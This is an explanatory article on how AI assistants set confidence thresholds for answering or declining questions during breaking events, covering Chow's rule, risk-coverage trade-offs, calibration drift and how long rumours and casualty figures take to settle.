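# Abstention thresholds for AI assistants during breaking events

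## What an abstention threshold is and why breaking news strains it

An abstention threshold is the lowest confidence at which a question-answering system gives an answer instead of declining. The idea predates chatbots. Statisticians say a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) has a reject option if it can decline to classify hard cases, and machine-learning researchers use the term selective prediction when a system answers only some of the questions it receives. AI assistants built on large language models must also choose whether to answer when people ask about a shooting, an earthquake or a contested election within hours of the event, while reports conflict and nobody can yet check them.

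In an invented case, a man opens fire at noon in a covered market in an American city. At two o'clock a woman who lives four streets away asks an assistant whether a second gunman is at large. A local television station, citing an unnamed law enforcement official, has reported that officers are looking for another man. A national news site has repeated the story, crediting the station. Forty minutes before she asked, the police wrote that one suspect was dead and mentioned nobody else. A witness has posted that the shots came from two directions.

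### From the question to an answer or an abstention

The assistant in this case is retrieval-augmented, meaning it is a language model that searches for documents and uses them to answer. It needs search because the attack happened after its training ended. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six commercial chatbots over fourteen days in February 2026, drawing each question from a BBC News report of the same day. When they switched search off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. With search on, over 70% of errors occurred when the chatbot had found the wrong source or nothing relevant. Chatbots that found the right article almost always took the right answer from it. But a BBC journalist had already published the answer to every question in the study, while the right article about the attack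 may not exist yet.

The assistant then reads the four results it found. They provide fewer than four independent pieces of evidence, because the national site relies entirely on the station, which relies entirely on its official. On the Media's *The Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* (2013), a guide from an American public radio programme, warned listeners about stories that cite another news outlet and stories that cite an unnamed official. An editor at the New York Times told the programme that such an official might be a federal agent or just a patrol officer, and that listeners cannot tell which.

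From this material the assistant forms a candidate answer, such as "no, there is no second gunman", and attaches a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. Suppose the score is 0.80. Past attacks are a reason to raise it. The FBI's *Active Shooter Incidents* (2019) counts 277 incidents in the United States from 2000 to 2018, 273 of them with a single shooter. The FBI's *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States, 2024* (2025) lists 227 shooters in 223 incidents from 2020 to 2024, so at least 219 incidents had one shooter. For 2025, the bureau counted 34 incidents, each with a man acting alone, according to a radio station's item, *FBI Reports 42% Rise in Active Shooter Incidents in 2025* (2026). On the Media said "There's almost never a second shooter", although early reports named possible extra gunmen at the Washington Navy Yard, at Sandy Hook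 and in many other attacks.

An assistant that relied on this base rate alone would answer "no" after every attack and be right about 98% of the time, but it would be wrong in the few cases where the question matters most. According to the FBI, two males aged 16 and 18 killed one person and wounded two with a single handgun in Charlotte, North Carolina, in July 2024, and police caught them two days later. More than one attacker also took part in the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney that left 15 people dead, according to The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*. The FBI's counts also leave out gang violence, domestic disputes and shootings in the course of other crimes, so two hours after the first shots, nobody may know whether the market shooting belongs in the count.

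The last step compares the score with the threshold. Here the assistant would answer at a threshold of 0.75 but abstain at 0.90. A rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 sets the threshold by weighing the harm of errors against the harm of abstentions, but developers can also tune it on questions whose answers they know. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tuned theirs on 500 such questions and arrived at 0.60. Their method replaces the names in the question and the documents with invented ones, three times over, and measures how often the answer changes to match. With exact matching, a score of at least 0.60 therefore means at least two matches in three trials, not a 60% chance of being right.

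How well a threshold works depends partly on what compares it with the confidence score. Some developers write the threshold into the prompt and leave the comparison to the model. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to the number. Four frontier models in an earlier test by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, so model size may partly explain the failure. A separate program that reads the score and applies the threshold avoids the problem, if the score is reliable.

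Abstention means declining to answer, with or without a reason. Researchers often define it more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, and *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of the behaviour, both count replies that express uncertainty as abstentions. For breaking news, it is more useful to treat such replies as a separate category, hedged answers, between assertion and silence. The woman near the market could get this hedged answer: "At 1:20 p.m. police said one suspect was dead and mentioned no other; one station reports a search for a second man."

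### Coverage and selective risk on ten questions

To test whether a threshold works, developers need ground truth, meaning settled facts they can check answers against. They can get it from an older event. For example, they could ask the assistant ten questions about a similar attack from the year before, now that the investigation is closed, and mark its answers.

| Question about last year's attack | Confidence | Answer |
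|---|---|---|
| Which city was it in? | 0.95 | right |
| Which building was it in? | 0.95 | right |
| Did the attacker survive? | 0.90 | right |
| When did the first shots fall? | 0.90 | right |
| Which hospital took the wounded? | 0.90 | right |
| Was there a second gunman? | 0.80 | right |
| What weapon did the attacker use? | 0.80 | wrong |
| How many people died? | 0.70 | right |
| What was the attacker's name? | 0.60 | right |
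| What was the motive? | 0.50 | wrong |

The confidence scores average 0.80, and eight of the ten answers are right. Overall, the assistant is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration should also hold at each level, so that four in five answers scored 0.80 are right, but ten questions are far too few to test that.

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those it answers. If the assistant answers *A* of *n* questions and gets *W* of them wrong, coverage is *A*/*n* and selective risk is *W*/*A*. Both depend on the threshold:

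| Threshold | Answered | Coverage | Wrong | Selective risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 100% | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 50% | 0 | 0% | 3 |

Going from 0.75 to 0.90 gets rid of the last error, the one about the weapon. It also silences the correct answer about the second gunman, which had the same score. Declining a question that the available evidence would have answered is over-abstention, and a selective risk of zero can hide a lot of it. Nor does selective risk distinguish between errors: a wrong weapon and a wrong "no second gunman" each count once. (Readers who go on to the literature on conformal prediction, where a system returns a set of candidate answers, will meet "coverage" in another sense, as the share of those sets that contain the truth.)

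### Three reasons to decline

An assistant may say "I can't answer that" for different reasons. The model may not know because its search missed a police press conference. Perhaps nobody knows yet because officers are still searching a market room by room. Or the company that runs the assistant may have forbidden the topic.

Wen and colleagues sort the grounds for abstaining in nearly the same way, by the model's knowledge, the query (which may concern something no human or model could know) and human values. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, call declining for safety reasons "safety refusal", which can happen even when the model is able to answer. They group uncertainty and missing evidence under "epistemic abstention". Thresholds apply only to epistemic abstention. A company that bars its assistant from discussing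 a contested election wants it to decline whether its confidence is 0.50 or 0.99, so adjusting the threshold doesn't affect that rule.

An assistant may be unable to answer a question because it lacks information that others have, in which case another search may help, or because nobody knows the answer yet, in which case only waiting will. Kirichenko and colleagues separate these cases in their test, with a "stale" category for events after the model's training and an "answer unknown" category for questions that have no documented, agreed answer. The second-gunman question fits neither category very well, because it has no agreed answer at two o'clock but probably will by the end of the week. Its resolution delay, the time between a claim's first appearance and its confirmation or refutation, sets it apart. For rumours, this delay can run from minutes to days.

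A single confidence score blurs these distinctions. Nguyen and colleagues observe that existing methods measure either the model's uncertainty or whether the evidence is sufficient, and that a model can be confident even when the evidence is insufficient. In their example, a model is asked who runs P&G and given documents that never name the chief executive, but it may still confidently supply a name from memory. After the market attack, a model trained on years of reports about lone gunmen could likewise answer "no" with high confidence, even though the documents it was given don't settle the question. It is debatable whether that is a fault, since a base rate is evidence too. But it is evidence about other attacks, and the woman would want to know that the reply relies on them.

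### What a fixed threshold takes for granted

Developers who set a fixed threshold assume that calibration will stay stable, that the consequences of answering and abstaining will too, and that someone will check the answers soon enough to catch a fault. Breaking events upset all three assumptions.

Calibration gets worse during breaking news because the source material is different. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) notes that early claims in a crisis are often fragmented, exaggerated or contradictory. The record of last year's attack, by contrast, is clear and consistent. Suppose the assistant answers the same ten questions about the market with the same scores, but three of the top seven answers are wrong instead of one. At a threshold of 0.75, coverage is still 70%, but selective risk rises from 14% to 43%. A stricter threshold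 may not help much. If two of those errors are among the five answers that score 0.90 or more, selective risk at a threshold of 0.90 is 40%.

Even much milder changes make thresholds less reliable. Moon calibrated a threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another; at 0.75 it scored worse than just offering the model the words "I abstain". *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, improved calibration on some unfamiliar question sets but still left gaps. A change can also make a system too cautious. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a work on fast classifiers, gives an example in which the proportion of positive cases changes. Accuracy drops modestly, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0.01 to 0.15, and the classifier becomes underconfident, which would make it abstain too often.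 Shifting every score to suit the new proportion fixes the problem in this example, but doing so requires knowing that proportion.

Outsiders can see commercial assistants' mistakes but can hardly judge how well calibrated the assistants are. GPT-4's technical report was the last for a major frontier model to include calibration curves, according to a survey in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026). After activist Charlie Kirk was killed in Utah, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI gave false and contradictory accounts, some denying the shooting and some naming the wrong suspects, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025). Grok also repeatedly misidentified the man who wrested a gun from one of the Bondi attackers, The Standard reported. Neither account gives confidence scores, so the failures could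 equally be due to a badly calibrated threshold or to no threshold at all.

The harm done by a wrong answer and the harm done by giving no answer also change as an event unfolds. At two o'clock the woman is deciding whether to leave her flat. A wrong "no" could send her into the path of an armed man, a wrong "yes" could keep her from collecting a child, and an abstention leaves her with only four conflicting reports. By the next evening all of these harms may have shrunk, but probably at different rates. The threshold should rise with the harm of a wrong answer and fall with the harm of no answer. Both harms are greatest in the first hours, so it isn't obvious whether the threshold should be higher or lower then.

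Breaking news can also delay the checking of an assistant's answers. Among the 2024 attacks that the FBI describes, a gunman in Kentucky was found dead five days later, and one in Anchorage was arrested after about three weeks. Six of the 227 shooters of 2020–2024 were still at large when the bureau wrote its report. Even a published correction may not reach the assistant's answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked chatbots about false claims before and after writing about them, and several models gave misinformation each time. Until the truth is known, a developer can measure coverage exactly as the market questions come in, but can't measure selective risk, which requires ground truth. The developer therefore can't tell whether a coverage of 70% comes with a risk of 14% or 43%.

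## How long facts stay unsettled in the first hours

Facts about a breaking event can stay unsettled in several ways. Somebody will probably confirm or refute a claim such as "a second gunman is at large." Death tolls and vote totals are not settled all at once, because officials publish one number and then revise it. Some claims are never settled, because the evidence is gone or nobody looks for it. An assistant that waits an hour before answering may therefore learn whether there was a second gunman, but it will only replace one provisional death toll with another, and on some questions it will learn nothing.

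### True and false rumours on Twitter

Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, measured how long rumours stayed unsettled in nine news events from August 2014 to March 2015. Five were large breaking stories: the Ferguson unrest, the Ottawa shooting, the Sydney café siege, the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. The other four were specific rumours, such as a report that the singer Prince would play a secret show in Toronto. The researchers defined a rumour as a circulating claim that nobody had yet verified, which could turn out to be true. They collected tweets as each story unfolded and kept the widely retweeted ones. Once the facts had emerged, journalists on the team marked the tweets that had introduced rumours. They found 2,695 rumour threads, each consisting of a tweet and its replies, and drew 330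 at random for close study.

Of these 330 rumours, 159 proved true, 68 proved false and 103 remained unverified. Where possible, the journalists also identified the tweet that, in their judgement, resolved the rumour. The median time from the first post to the resolving tweet was about 2 hours for true rumours and more than 14 hours for false ones. The vast majority of true rumours were resolved within 5 hours, while many false ones were still unresolved after 10. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that disproving a claim is harder than proving it. In the market attack, a single arrest could confirm that there was a second gunman, but the police would have to search the whole area to rule one out.

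Before the resolving tweet arrived, tweets about false rumours sounded certain about as often as tweets about true ones. Among tweets that took a position, the median share that sounded certain was 62% for false rumours and 58% for true ones. Tweets about false rumours also offered evidence, such as a link or a quotation, about as often (89% against 85%). An assistant that reads such posts may learn more from how long a claim has been unresolved than from how sure people sound.

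The two medians are less reliable than the design suggests. The journalists found a resolving tweet for only 129 of the 227 rumours that proved true or false. Some of the other 98 may have been resolved outside Twitter or after the collection ended, and if late resolutions are missing, the medians are too short. The threads also overlap, because they belong to 140 stories, of which only 41 have a resolving tweet. The researchers picked candidates by retweets, with a cut-off as high as 100 for the largest events, so they missed obscure claims.

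Popularity may affect the delay. *When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (2026) examined Reddit discussions about AI agents and found that, in one forum, the first sign of verification took markedly longer to appear in high-scoring threads than in others. The study included threads that had no such sign, counting them as still awaiting verification when the data ended.

### Newer measurements and claims that never settle

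Most newer studies measure how long corrections take, especially Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). Users write notes on posts, other users rate them, and X displays notes that reach "helpful" status. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) measured the wait for a first helpful note. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) and *Better with Experience* (2026) measured two waits for health posts, one for someone to write a note and one for raters to reach a verdict on it. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) studied ordinary replies that fact-check a post.

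Facts take longer to settle during elections. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) searched Google for professional fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated narratives about the 2022 American midterms. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) measured time from when a user first asked Grok, the AI assistant on X, whether a post was true.

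| Work | Interval | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Zubiaga and colleagues | First tweet to resolving tweet, true rumours | about 2 hours |
| Zubiaga and colleagues | First tweet to resolving tweet, false rumours | over 14 hours |
| *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* | Misleading post to first fact-checking reply | 6 minutes |
| *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* | Post to first helpful note | 15.3 hours |
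| *Beyond the Crowd* | Health post to first note, then to verdict | 10.4 hours, then 7.2 |
| *Better with Experience* | Health post to first note, then to verdict | 6.1–7.1 hours, then 6.4–7.3 |
| Wack and Warren | First question to Grok to displayed note | 7.3 hours |
| Wack and colleagues | First appearance of a narrative to first fact-check | 4 days |

An assistant that searches X can find somebody disputing a misleading post within minutes, but a credible verdict takes most of a day. The median time for a helpful note is 15.3 hours, close to the figure for false rumours a decade earlier, although the two measurements start and end at different points. The mean is 65.7 hours because some posts wait far longer. None of these newer works measures how long true claims take to be confirmed, so the two-hour figure still depends on tweets from 2014 and 2015.

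People often ask Grok about a post before it has a Community Note. Wack and Warren found 968 posts that users asked Grok about and that eventually displayed a note, but only 55 had one before the first question. Grok's median reply time was 59 seconds. Displayed notes aren't always final either. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), about one in five of the 6,757 posts with a helpful note had a further change of status within 48 hours.

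Many claims never get a verdict. Wack and colleagues found no fact-check for 72 of their 135 election narratives, and whether a narrative was checked depended more on the type of claim than on how widely it spread. Fact-checkers covered all nine narratives about statistically improbable results but only 6 of the 32 about voters being kept from voting, perhaps because first-person accounts are hard to falsify. *Beyond the Crowd* reports that 87.9% of notes on health posts never collect enough ratings to reach a verdict. Some of the claims without verdicts may have been easy to settle for anyone who tried, but an assistant that waits for a verdict on them will never get one.

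### What a lack of confirmation implies

If true rumours settle sooner than false ones, a rumour that is still open after several hours is less likely to be true than it was at the start. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let *p* be the probability at the start that the rumour is true, and let *S*<sub>T</sub>(*t*) and *S*<sub>F</sub>(*t*) be the shares of true and false rumours that are still open after *t* hours. Then:

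P(true | still open at *t*) = *p* · *S*<sub>T</sub>(*t*) / [*p* · *S*<sub>T</sub>(*t*) + (1 − *p*) · *S*<sub>F</sub>(*t*)]

This example uses *p* = 0.70, because 159 of the 227 settled rumours on Twitter were true. It also assumes that delays are exponential, so an open rumour is as likely to settle in its tenth hour as in its first. With medians of 2 hours for true rumours and 14 hours for false ones, *S*<sub>T</sub>(*t*) = 2<sup>−*t*/2</sup> and *S*<sub>F</sub>(*t*) = 2<sup>−*t*/14</sup>. After five hours, 18% of true rumours and 78% of false ones are still open, so the probability that an open rumour is true is 0.124 / (0.124 + 0.234), or about 35%. The odds that it is true halve every 2 hours and 20 minutes.

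The last column of the table differs only in assuming that 30% of rumours never settle, whether true or false. This is close to the share that stayed unverified on Twitter (103 of 330).

| Hours without an answer | Chance it is true, if every rumour settles eventually | Chance it is true, if 30% never settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 56% | 62% |
| 5 | 35% | 54% |
| 10 | 11% | 51% |
| 24 | 0.2% | 58% |

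If every rumour settles eventually, ten hours without confirmation is strong evidence that a rumour is false. If 30% never settle, the probability that it is true falls to a minimum of about 51% and then rises back towards 70%, because most of the rumours still open by then will never settle. The shape of the delay distribution matters much less. False rumours on Twitter tended to settle late, often after 15 to 20 hours, so an exponential curve fits their delays only roughly. But even if no false rumour settled in the first ten hours, the middle column would be 54%, 29% and 7% at 2, 5 and 10 hours.

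The inference depends mainly on whether somebody is looking for the answer and would publish it. Police are looking for the second gunman, but perhaps nobody is checking one voter's account of being turned away from a polling station.

Fact-checkers' silence is especially weak evidence against a claim, because they rarely confirm anything. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 professional organisations rated a claim true, and X's rules prevent it from displaying a note that confirms a post. Yet of the questioned posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51% true. If half of true rumours and 30% of false ones never settle, a rumour still unsettled after ten hours has a 62% probability of being true, not far below the starting probability.

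The starting figure of 70% also needs replacing for most questions, because it describes the mix of rumours that journalists found in nine stories. Nearly all attacks, for example, have a single attacker. If an assistant first gave the report of a second gunman a 10% chance, 2 hours and 20 minutes without confirmation would cut that to about 5% under the simple version of the formula. Its confidence that there was no second gunman would rise from 90% to about 95% without any new documents, provided that its search would have found a confirmation if one existed. The difference in delays also affects developers, because the first answers they can grade will mostly concern true claims.

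### Figures that officials revise

A magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck Colombia on 10 August 2026. Five days later the national disaster agency lowered the death toll from 294 to 289 and the number of missing from 320 to 143, according to El Universal's *UNGRD reduce cifra de víctimas mortales del terremoto* (2026). The agency said it was checking its first data against official records, including the attorney general's. By 20 August the death toll had risen to 319 and the number of missing to 260, according to CNN Chile's *Terremoto en Colombia* (2026). MercoPress' *Colombia's earthquake toll rises to 329 dead and more than 300,000 affected* (2026) reported 329 dead and 247 missing a day later.

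These revisions came after days of work, and in the first hours an agency has had little time to compare records. The newest figure is not necessarily correct either, as Srikanth and Petley (2026) point out in *Why counting disaster fatalities is harder than it looks*. Counts change as missing people turn up alive and injured people die, but whoever keeps the count must also decide what the event was and which deaths it caused. Two careful counts can therefore differ permanently, because the correct toll depends partly on those definitions.

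This makes it unclear what a confidence score for a death toll refers to. On the evening of 15 August, an assistant could have been almost certain that the agency's latest figure was 289, and almost equally certain that the final figure would be different. A developer grading the answer "289" a week later would have marked it wrong. "The disaster agency had confirmed 289 deaths by 6:30 p.m. on 15 August" would still be right, and "between 280 and 330" would have fitted all four published tolls. Before comparing a score with a threshold, a developer has to decide which of these claims the assistant is making.

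Vote totals usually change in a more orderly way, as officials add batches of ballots to a running count. A candidate's lead can still vanish if the late batches come from different places or from postal voters. An assistant that reports a lead should give the time of the count and the share of ballots counted, and treat "who won?" as a separate question with a much lower confidence score.

### Predicting how long an answer lasts

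Some researchers try to predict how long a fact will stay true, which is different from how long people must wait to learn it. A report that a gunman is at large may be true at one o'clock and false at three because the police have caught him. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, call this task "fact duration prediction". Their example is that the last Summer Olympics were in Athens, which stayed true for four years. The system lowers its confidence in an answer if more time has passed since the model's training than the fact is likely to last.

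The researchers first tested a threshold without such an adjustment. They used two question-answering systems trained on 2018 answers and 322 questions, 157 of which had different answers by 2021. A threshold that gave 55% accuracy on the 2018 answers gave only 27% and 22% on the 2021 answers. When the researchers set confidence to zero for every answer that had changed, accuracy above the threshold rose to 48% and 39%.

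A deployed system has no information about which answers have changed, so Zhang and Choi trained a language model to estimate how long facts last. They added the word "lasting" and two blanks to each statement and used the model's representation of the blanks to predict a duration. The training examples came from a database of dated facts and from news sentences that mention a duration, such as a footballer's 12-month contract. The model's estimates were within three years of the true duration 65% of the time, compared with 11% for a baseline that always predicted the average. Using the estimates to adjust confidence cut calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) by 50–60%.

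Most of the facts in this test last from months to decades. An estimate of how long a fact will last can be off by three years and still be tolerable for Olympic hosts, but it would be useless for a death toll. The same comparison would work for breaking news if developers measured the age of the retrieved document instead of the age of the model, but they would need estimates in hours.

*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) uses a finer scale, sorting 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from "within an hour" to "never". It also marks 1,121 questions whose class depends on the circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, can change within hours during the Games but not between them. Questions about breaking events are often of this sort. The answer to whether a market is safe to visit can stay the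 same for years, then change by the minute during an emergency.

Six open-weight language models did poorly at assigning the classes. The best, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, chose the exact class for 52% of questions and came within one class for 79%. The researchers then gave it the same questions in two contexts that called for different classes. It was right 47% of the time in the first context and 45% in the second, but right in both only 15% of the time. If its success in one context were independent of its success in the other, it would have been right in both about 21% of the time, so the model seems to have had trouble changing its estimate when the circumstances changed.

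Newer models may do better, and the labels are imperfect. Another language model, Llama 3.3, produced them by classifying each question 13 times. When Piryani and colleagues had graduate students label 240 questions, the students' majority choice matched the dataset's label for 76%. A developer could avoid the harder part of the task by telling the assistant that an event is under way. Such context usually improved the models' estimates on questions whose class depends on circumstances, but it made some estimates worse on questions whose class is fixed. The assistant would therefore also have to recognise which facts about the event, such as the city it happened in, will not change.

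## The fixed threshold: Chow's rule and selective prediction

The theory of when to abstain began with machines that read printed characters. Poor printing and equipment noise made some characters ambiguous, and a machine could either guess at them or reject them. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated this as a problem in statistical decision theory. He assigned a penalty to each possible outcome in advance, then chose the decisions with the lowest expected penalty. Chow extended the analysis in 1970, and researchers now call the result Chow's rule.

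### Deriving the rule

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs *C*<sub>e</sub> and silence costs *C*<sub>s</sub>. If the assistant's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) · *C*<sub>e</sub>, while abstaining always costs *C*<sub>s</sub>. Answering is at least as cheap when

(1 − *p*) · *C*<sub>e</sub> ≤ *C*<sub>s</sub>, or equivalently *p* ≥ 1 − *C*<sub>s</sub>/*C*<sub>e</sub>.

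With *C*<sub>e</sub> = 10 and *C*<sub>s</sub> = 2, the threshold is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. An answer with a confidence of 0.90 has an expected loss of 1, which is less than the loss of 2 for silence, while an answer with a confidence of 0.70 has an expected loss of 3. The assistant's "no" to the question about a second gunman has a confidence of 0.80, exactly at the threshold, so answering and abstaining have the same expected loss. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) has the classifier abstain in a tie.

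The threshold depends only on how bad an abstention is relative to an error, so a developer doesn't have to price a wrong answer in money. The developer only has to judge how many abstentions are as bad as one error, which in this example is five. If an abstention is as bad as an error, the threshold falls to zero and the assistant should always answer. On a yes-or-no question, abstaining never helps if it is at least half as bad as an error, because the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 0.5.

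No other rule has a lower average loss, provided that *p* is correct. Soen (2025) gives a short proof in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*. The total loss is a sum over questions, and the decision on one question doesn't affect the loss on another, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss each time gives the lowest expected total. During a breaking event, thousands of people may ask the same question and get the same wrong answer. This repetition doesn't change the expected loss unless a thousand identical errors do more than a thousand times the harm of one, for instance by starting a rumour.

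The same argument applies when errors vary in size. The assistant should abstain whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from abstaining. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) applied this to numerical estimates in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, using squared error as the loss. The best estimate is then the mean, and the system should abstain when the variance exceeds the loss from abstaining. If an assistant's estimate of a death toll has a standard deviation of 20, the variance is 400, so the assistant should give a figure only if the loss from abstaining is at least 400 on the same scale.

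### The trade-off between errors and abstentions

Chow's rule gives the lowest average cost, but results on a small sample can be quite different. The table shows the results of applying six thresholds to the ten answers about last year's attack, with the same costs of 10 and 2. The last column gives the average cost over many such sets of questions if the scores were perfectly calibrated.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost on these ten | Average cost if calibrated |
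|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 90% | 11% | 12 | 17 |
| 0.70 | 80% | 13% | 14 | 15 |
| 0.80 | 70% | 14% | 16 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 50% | 0% | 10 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 20% | 0% | 16 | 17 |

Thresholds of 0.80 and 0.90 tie in the last column because the only answers between them scored exactly 0.80, where answering and abstaining carry the same penalty. On the actual ten answers, 0.90 has the lowest penalty and 0.60 the second lowest. That ranking depends on one mistake, the answer about the weapon. If that answer had been right, the penalty would have been 2 at a threshold of 0.60 and still 10 at 0.90.

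Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, use it to describe what a system can achieve, from answering everything at one end to making no errors at the other. Chow had called this the trade-off between error and rejection and shown that, when the probabilities are fully known, risk on the best possible curve rises with coverage. For the ten questions, however, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 lowers coverage but increases selective risk from 11% to 14%, because it removes two right answers and no wrong ones.

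The costs determine the best point on the curve. Answering one more question saves *C*<sub>s</sub> and adds *C*<sub>e</sub> times the chance of being wrong, so coverage should grow until the next answer's chance of being wrong reaches *C*<sub>s</sub>/*C*<sub>e</sub>. With *C*<sub>e</sub> = 10 and *C*<sub>s</sub> = 2, that limit is 20%. It applies to the least certain answer the assistant gives, so the average over all its answers is lower. If the scores were calibrated, the seven answers scoring 0.80 or higher would contain 0.8 errors on average, a selective risk of about 11%.

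El-Yaniv and Wiener concentrated on the end of the curve where the system makes no errors. They assumed that the training examples contain no mistakes and that the correct classification rule is among the candidates the learner considers. Their strategy keeps every candidate that fits all the examples and answers only where the remaining candidates agree. Since the correct rule is one of them, the answers can't be wrong. With a finite number of candidates, the share of cases the system declines shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*m* as the number of examples, *m*, grows. With infinitely many candidates, that share may not shrink. They constructed a set of cases on which any linear classifier that must avoid all errors has to decline everything.

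The assistant could do something similar with accounts of the market attack. All the accounts that fit the four reports agree on the city, but only some include a second gunman. The assistant would therefore name the city and decline to say whether there was a second gunman. But at two o'clock one of the reports may be false. In that case the assistant has thrown out the true account, and agreement among the remaining ones would not prove an answer correct.

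### Setting a limit instead of a price

Chow's rule is hard to apply when a developer doesn't know how much worse an error is than an abstention. They may not know, for example, whether a wrong answer about a gunman is as bad as five abstentions or fifty. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) make the same objection in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, using the example of a self-driving car, where someone would have to quantify how bad it is to make an error and how bad it is to hand control back to the driver. They prefer to set the error rate directly.

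*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) defines two versions of this approach. The "bounded-improvement" model maximises coverage while keeping selective risk at or below a target. The "bounded-abstention" model minimises selective risk while keeping coverage at or above a target, much as Chow proposed in 1957. On the ten questions, a maximum selective risk of 12% gives a threshold of 0.60, and a minimum coverage of 50% gives 0.90.

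A minimum coverage makes most sense when a person handles the cases the system declines. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (Sousa and Cardoso, 2018) describes systems that decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to an expert. If the expert has time for only a tenth of the cases, the system has to decide the other nine tenths. An assistant that declines to answer the woman near the market usually has nobody to pass her question to, so a limit on errors seems more natural.

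Such a limit has its own weakness, because it constrains only the average error rate. Suppose people ask 100 questions about the attack. The assistant is certain to be right on 90 of them, such as which city it happened in, and has a 50% chance of being right on each of the other ten. It can guess on those ten and still meet a 5% limit, because the 90 easy questions bring its expected error rate down to 5%. Under Chow's rule, with a cost of 10 for an error and 2 for declining, it would decline the ten hard questions at a total cost of 20, since guessing would cost 50 on average.

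Geifman and El-Yaniv worked out how to use a sample of graded answers to choose a threshold that meets a limit on the error rate. Their method sorts the answers by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle of the list. It counts the errors among the answers at or above that threshold and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If this upper bound is below the limit, the method tries a lower threshold, which would raise coverage. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so a sample of *m* answers takes about log<sub>2</sub> *m* steps.

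The upper bound, *b*, comes from the binomial distribution. If there are *k* errors among *n* answers, *b* is the error rate at which so few errors would occur with a probability of only δ:

Σ<sub>*j*=0…*k*</sub> (*n* choose *j*) · *b*<sup>*j*</sup> · (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*−*j*</sup> = δ

When there are no errors, this reduces to (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup> = δ. All five answers that scored 0.90 or more in the table were right, but with δ = 0.05 they show only that the true error rate is probably below 45%. Lowering the bound to 5% requires 59 right answers and no errors. Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the method divides δ by the number of steps. For a sample of 100, the method takes seven steps, which raises the requirement from 59 right answers to 97.

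The researchers tested the method on image classifiers, allowing a 0.1% chance that the guarantee would fail. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, their classifier misclassified about 6.5% of all pictures. They used about 5,000 graded pictures to choose a threshold for a 1% error limit. On another 5,000, the classifier then answered 79% with an error rate of 0.92%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, coverage was only 21% even with a looser limit of 2%. In all the reported tests, the error rate on new pictures stayed below the calculated bound.

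This guarantee holds only if the graded sample and the new cases are drawn independently from the same source. News questions meet neither condition. Next week's attack will differ from last year's, and the answers to 59 questions about one attack are not independent, because a single mistaken police statement can make many of them wrong. A developer with several hundred graded questions from six attacks may have learned little more than they would from six independent observations.

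### When the scores are wrong

Chow's rule requires accurate probabilities, and language models often give poor ones. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that models were usually less confident in hallucinated answers than in correct ones, but were still highly confident in the hallucinated ones in many settings. Chow's rule can fail badly with such an overconfident model, even if the model's confidence roughly ranks answers by how likely they are to be correct, because wrong answers can still exceed the threshold.

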